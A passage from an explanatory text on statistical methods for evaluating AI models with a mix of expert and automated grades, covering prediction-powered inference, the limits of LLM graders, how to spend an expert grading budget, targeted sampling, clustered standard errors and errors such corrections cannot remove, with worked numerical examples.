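With unlimited automated grades and the best weight, *n* expert grades give an estimate as precise as *n*/(1 − *r*²) expert grades would alone, where *r* is the correlation between expert and automated grades. In the example, *r* is 0.87 and *r*² is about 0.75, so 100 expert grades could match the precision of at most about 400. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same relationship as a rule of thumb for planning, in which the number of expert grades needed falls by a fraction of about *r*², here 75%.

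Such a high correlation may be hard to reach with the strongest models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) considered a grader whose verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the model it grades. They proved that 100 expert verdicts, combined with any number of verdicts from such a grader, can never give a more precise estimate than 200 expert verdicts alone. The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that experts grade a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased whatever the grader's errors.

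Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader judges both right and wrong answers correctly 90% of the time. The grader fails 90 of the 900 right answers and 90 of the 100 wrong ones, so half of its "fail" verdicts are mistakes. The squared correlation (*r*²) between its verdicts and the experts' is 0.39, so combining 100 expert verdicts with the automated ones gives at most the precision of 164 expert verdicts alone.

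A better grader raises the limit. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit rises from 2 to 4 times the number of expert verdicts. On exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain nearly always stayed below a factor of two, even with some graders that were stronger than the model they graded. The main exceptions were leading models grading much weaker ones. Earlier applications they reviewed rarely gained more than 50%.

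In scientific work, a grader may have an easier task than the model, particularly if it has a reference solution. The limit then need not apply, but the savings may still be modest. In QEDBENCH, which covers university-level proofs, GPT-5.2 Pro's pass/fail verdicts matched the experts' on about 82% of proofs. The experts passed only 68% of the proofs, so the grader was more accurate than the model and the limit does not apply. But the published error rates imply an *r*² of only 0.32, so adding the grader's verdicts would make 100 expert verdicts worth at most about 150. Grayzel's best cheap grader, which had reference solutions to competition problems, had a kappa of 0.72. The correlation must be at least that high, so 100 expert verdicts could be worth a little over 200.

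### Pass rates and rankings

Researchers now use these corrections to estimate language models' pass rates and to rank the models. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared prediction-powered inference with an older method from medical testing. The older method estimates the share of good responses that the grader passes (*q*₁) and the share of bad ones that it fails (*q*₀). If the grader passes a share *p* of all responses, the true pass rate is

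*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose a lenient grader passes 90% of good responses, 60% of bad ones and 75% overall. The true pass rate is (0.75 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.60) = 0.15/0.30, or 50%. Dividing by 0.30 more than triples any sampling error in the numerator. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples, and found the same in simulations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the same two error rates into a statistical model, which can let them differ between kinds of response.

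Rankings need more care because a grader may be lenient towards one model and harsh towards another. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an old model's answers to yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key for newer models. If the newer models correctly answer every question the old one got right, each additional correct answer is marked wrong, and the best model ranks last. A correction estimated on one model's responses therefore may not work for another's, so each model may need its own expert grades. At 100 grades per model, ranking ten models takes 1,000 expert grades.

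Some rankings are based on votes in which people choose between two responses, and a program may use earlier votes to pick the next pair of models to compare. The usual formulas assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on the votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes affect the choice of pairs.

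### How to spend 200 expert grades

An evaluator who can afford 200 expert grades could have experts grade 200 tasks once or 100 tasks twice. Suppose the model gives one response to each task. The *task variance*, *t*, measures how much the responses differ in quality from task to task, and the *residual variance*, *v*, measures how much experts differ over the same response. With *n* tasks and *k* grades for each, Miller's formula for repeated measurements gives

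Var = (*t* + *v*/*k*) / *n*

Let *t* be 0.04 and *v* be 0.12.

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, graded once | (0.04 + 0.12)/200 = 0.0008 | 0.028 |
| 100 tasks, graded twice | (0.04 + 0.06)/100 = 0.0010 | 0.032 |
| 40 tasks, graded five times | (0.04 + 0.024)/40 = 0.0016 | 0.040 |

Every design uses 200 grades in total, so disagreement among experts always contributes 0.12/200 to the variance. The designs differ only in the variance contributed by the tasks, which decreases as the number of tasks increases.

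Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved a similar result for finding the better of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two groups. With a large enough budget, one label on each of many items beats a majority vote on fewer items. If each label is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, which makes the expected gap between the classifiers' scores 1.42 times as large. Labelling three times as many items instead shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The result can fail if the label errors favour the worse classifier, or if new items are expensive.

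New scientific tasks often take a long time to write. If writing a task takes *c* times as long as grading a response, the best number of grades per task is about √(*cv*/*t*). In the example, a task that takes three hours to write and one hour to grade should get three grades. If a benchmark has only 60 tasks and one response per task, using 200 grades requires grading some responses more than once.

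More graders per task also help when the spread of opinion is what is being measured. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated model comparisons in *Forest vs Tree*, based on ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and similar qualities. More than ten raters per item often worked best when the measure took account of the full range of responses. But Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that adding items generally helps more than adding raters when the aim is to match the majority vote.

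Even an evaluator who only wants an average should have some responses graded twice. If every response has one grade, the evaluator cannot separate task variance from residual variance, and so cannot calculate the experts' reliability or choose the best design next time. The evaluator also cannot tell whether the automated grader disagrees with experts more than they disagree with one another. One compromise is to grade 160 tasks, 40 of them twice. This raises the standard error only slightly, from 0.028 to 0.030, and provides 40 direct comparisons between experts.

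The number of experts also matters, because even small differences in general leniency, like those between the HealthBench physicians, do not average out when a few people do all the grading. Suppose these differences account for 0.004 of the total variance of 0.16 in the example. The standard error then rises from 0.028 to 0.042 if four experts grade 50 tasks each, but only to 0.031 if twenty experts grade ten each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that accounting for each rater's habits across items increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result.

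### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Experts' time is worth most on responses that the automated grader is likely to have misjudged. But if experts grade only those, the average correction will be too large for the rest. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, solve this by giving each response a known chance *π* of going to an expert, and dividing by that chance:

*θ̂* = (1/*M*) Σ [*ĝ*ᵢ + (*g*ᵢ − *ĝ*ᵢ) *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ]

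Here *M* is the total number of responses, and *ξ*ᵢ is 1 if an expert grades response *i* and 0 otherwise. If a response has a 25% chance of selection, its correction counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar responses that no expert graded. The estimate is unbiased as long as every response has some chance of selection. The best selection probabilities are proportional to the size of the error the evaluator expects from the automated grader on each response.

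Suppose the automated grader's typical error is 0.05 on 800 easier responses and 0.32 on 200 harder ones, and experts can grade 100 of them. Under the proportional rule, experts grade about 38 of the easier responses and 62 of the harder ones. If the expert grades again have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.013, compared with 0.017 for a uniform random sample. A uniform sample would need about 200 expert grades to reach the same standard error.

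Targeted sampling requires the evaluator to know which responses are hard. An automated grader may be most confident about a polished proof with a hidden gap. If it mistook the 200 harder responses for easy ones, they would seldom go to experts, and the few that did would count about 20 times each. The standard error would then be about 0.023, worse than with uniform sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that this problem occurs when a model's uncertainty scores are poor. In practice, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that targeted sampling reduced the expert annotations needed by 15–28% on four benchmarks.

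The evaluator also has to decide how many responses experts should grade in the first place. For uniform sampling, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, show that the best share is

√[(*c*ₐ/*c*ₑ) × *E*/(*V* − *E*)]

where *c*ₐ and *c*ₑ are the costs of an automated and an expert grade, *E* is the automated grader's average squared error, and *V* is the variance of the expert grades. In the first example *E* is 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0325 and *V* is 0.09. If an expert grade costs 100 times as much as an automated one, experts should grade about 7.5% of the responses. If *E* is close to *V* or larger, the automated grades are not worth using in this way.

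### Several responses to one question

These calculations mostly treat responses as independent, but benchmarks often include several answers to the same question or several questions about the same text. A model that misunderstands the question or text will probably do badly on the whole group. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow for this. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

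Suppose the 1,000 automated grades in the first example came from ten responses to each of 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between grades for the same question. By the formula Kohli used to count a panel's independent votes, they would be equivalent to about 180 independent grades. If each of the 100 expert-graded responses came from a separate, additional question, the standard error would be 0.026 instead of 0.017, which loses most of the improvement over the 0.030 from expert grades alone. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates clustered standard errors from benchmark results.

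Using the same questions helps when comparing two models, because both tend to do badly on the same hard questions. Miller advises averaging the question-by-question differences between their scores. If each model's average has a standard error of 0.030 and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.030. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.042 and might hide a real difference.

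### Errors that no correction removes

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average grade but leaves the individual grades unchanged. The evaluator learns that the automated grades are 0.10 too high on average, but not which responses were overrated. A laboratory choosing one proposal to test, or a developer using the grades as training rewards, is still using grades that contain the original errors.

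The correction also fails if the expert sample is biased in an unknown way. A grader's leniency can vary by field, as it did in QEDBENCH. If experts graded only the fields they found convenient, the correction could be badly wrong for the other fields, and the confidence interval would not reflect this error. Reweighting can correct for an uneven sample only if the evaluator knows each response's chance of being selected and every response had a nonzero chance.

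A poor rubric can lead experts and the automated grader to make the same errors. Under the dye rubric, for example, Answer D doesn't get the control points even though its test is sound. If both kinds of grader follow the rubric, their grades agree, the correction is zero, and more grading makes the average more precise but still wrong.

The same happens when experts share a mistake. Suppose most of the experts accept a control that uses fresh dye, and the automated grader correctly rejects it. The method will treat the automated grader as too strict and raise the scores of the flawed answers. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), which tested two such corrections, acknowledges that it took expert labels as the truth even though they can be unreliable. More experts with the same training would probably repeat the mistake, but running the control would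 expose it.
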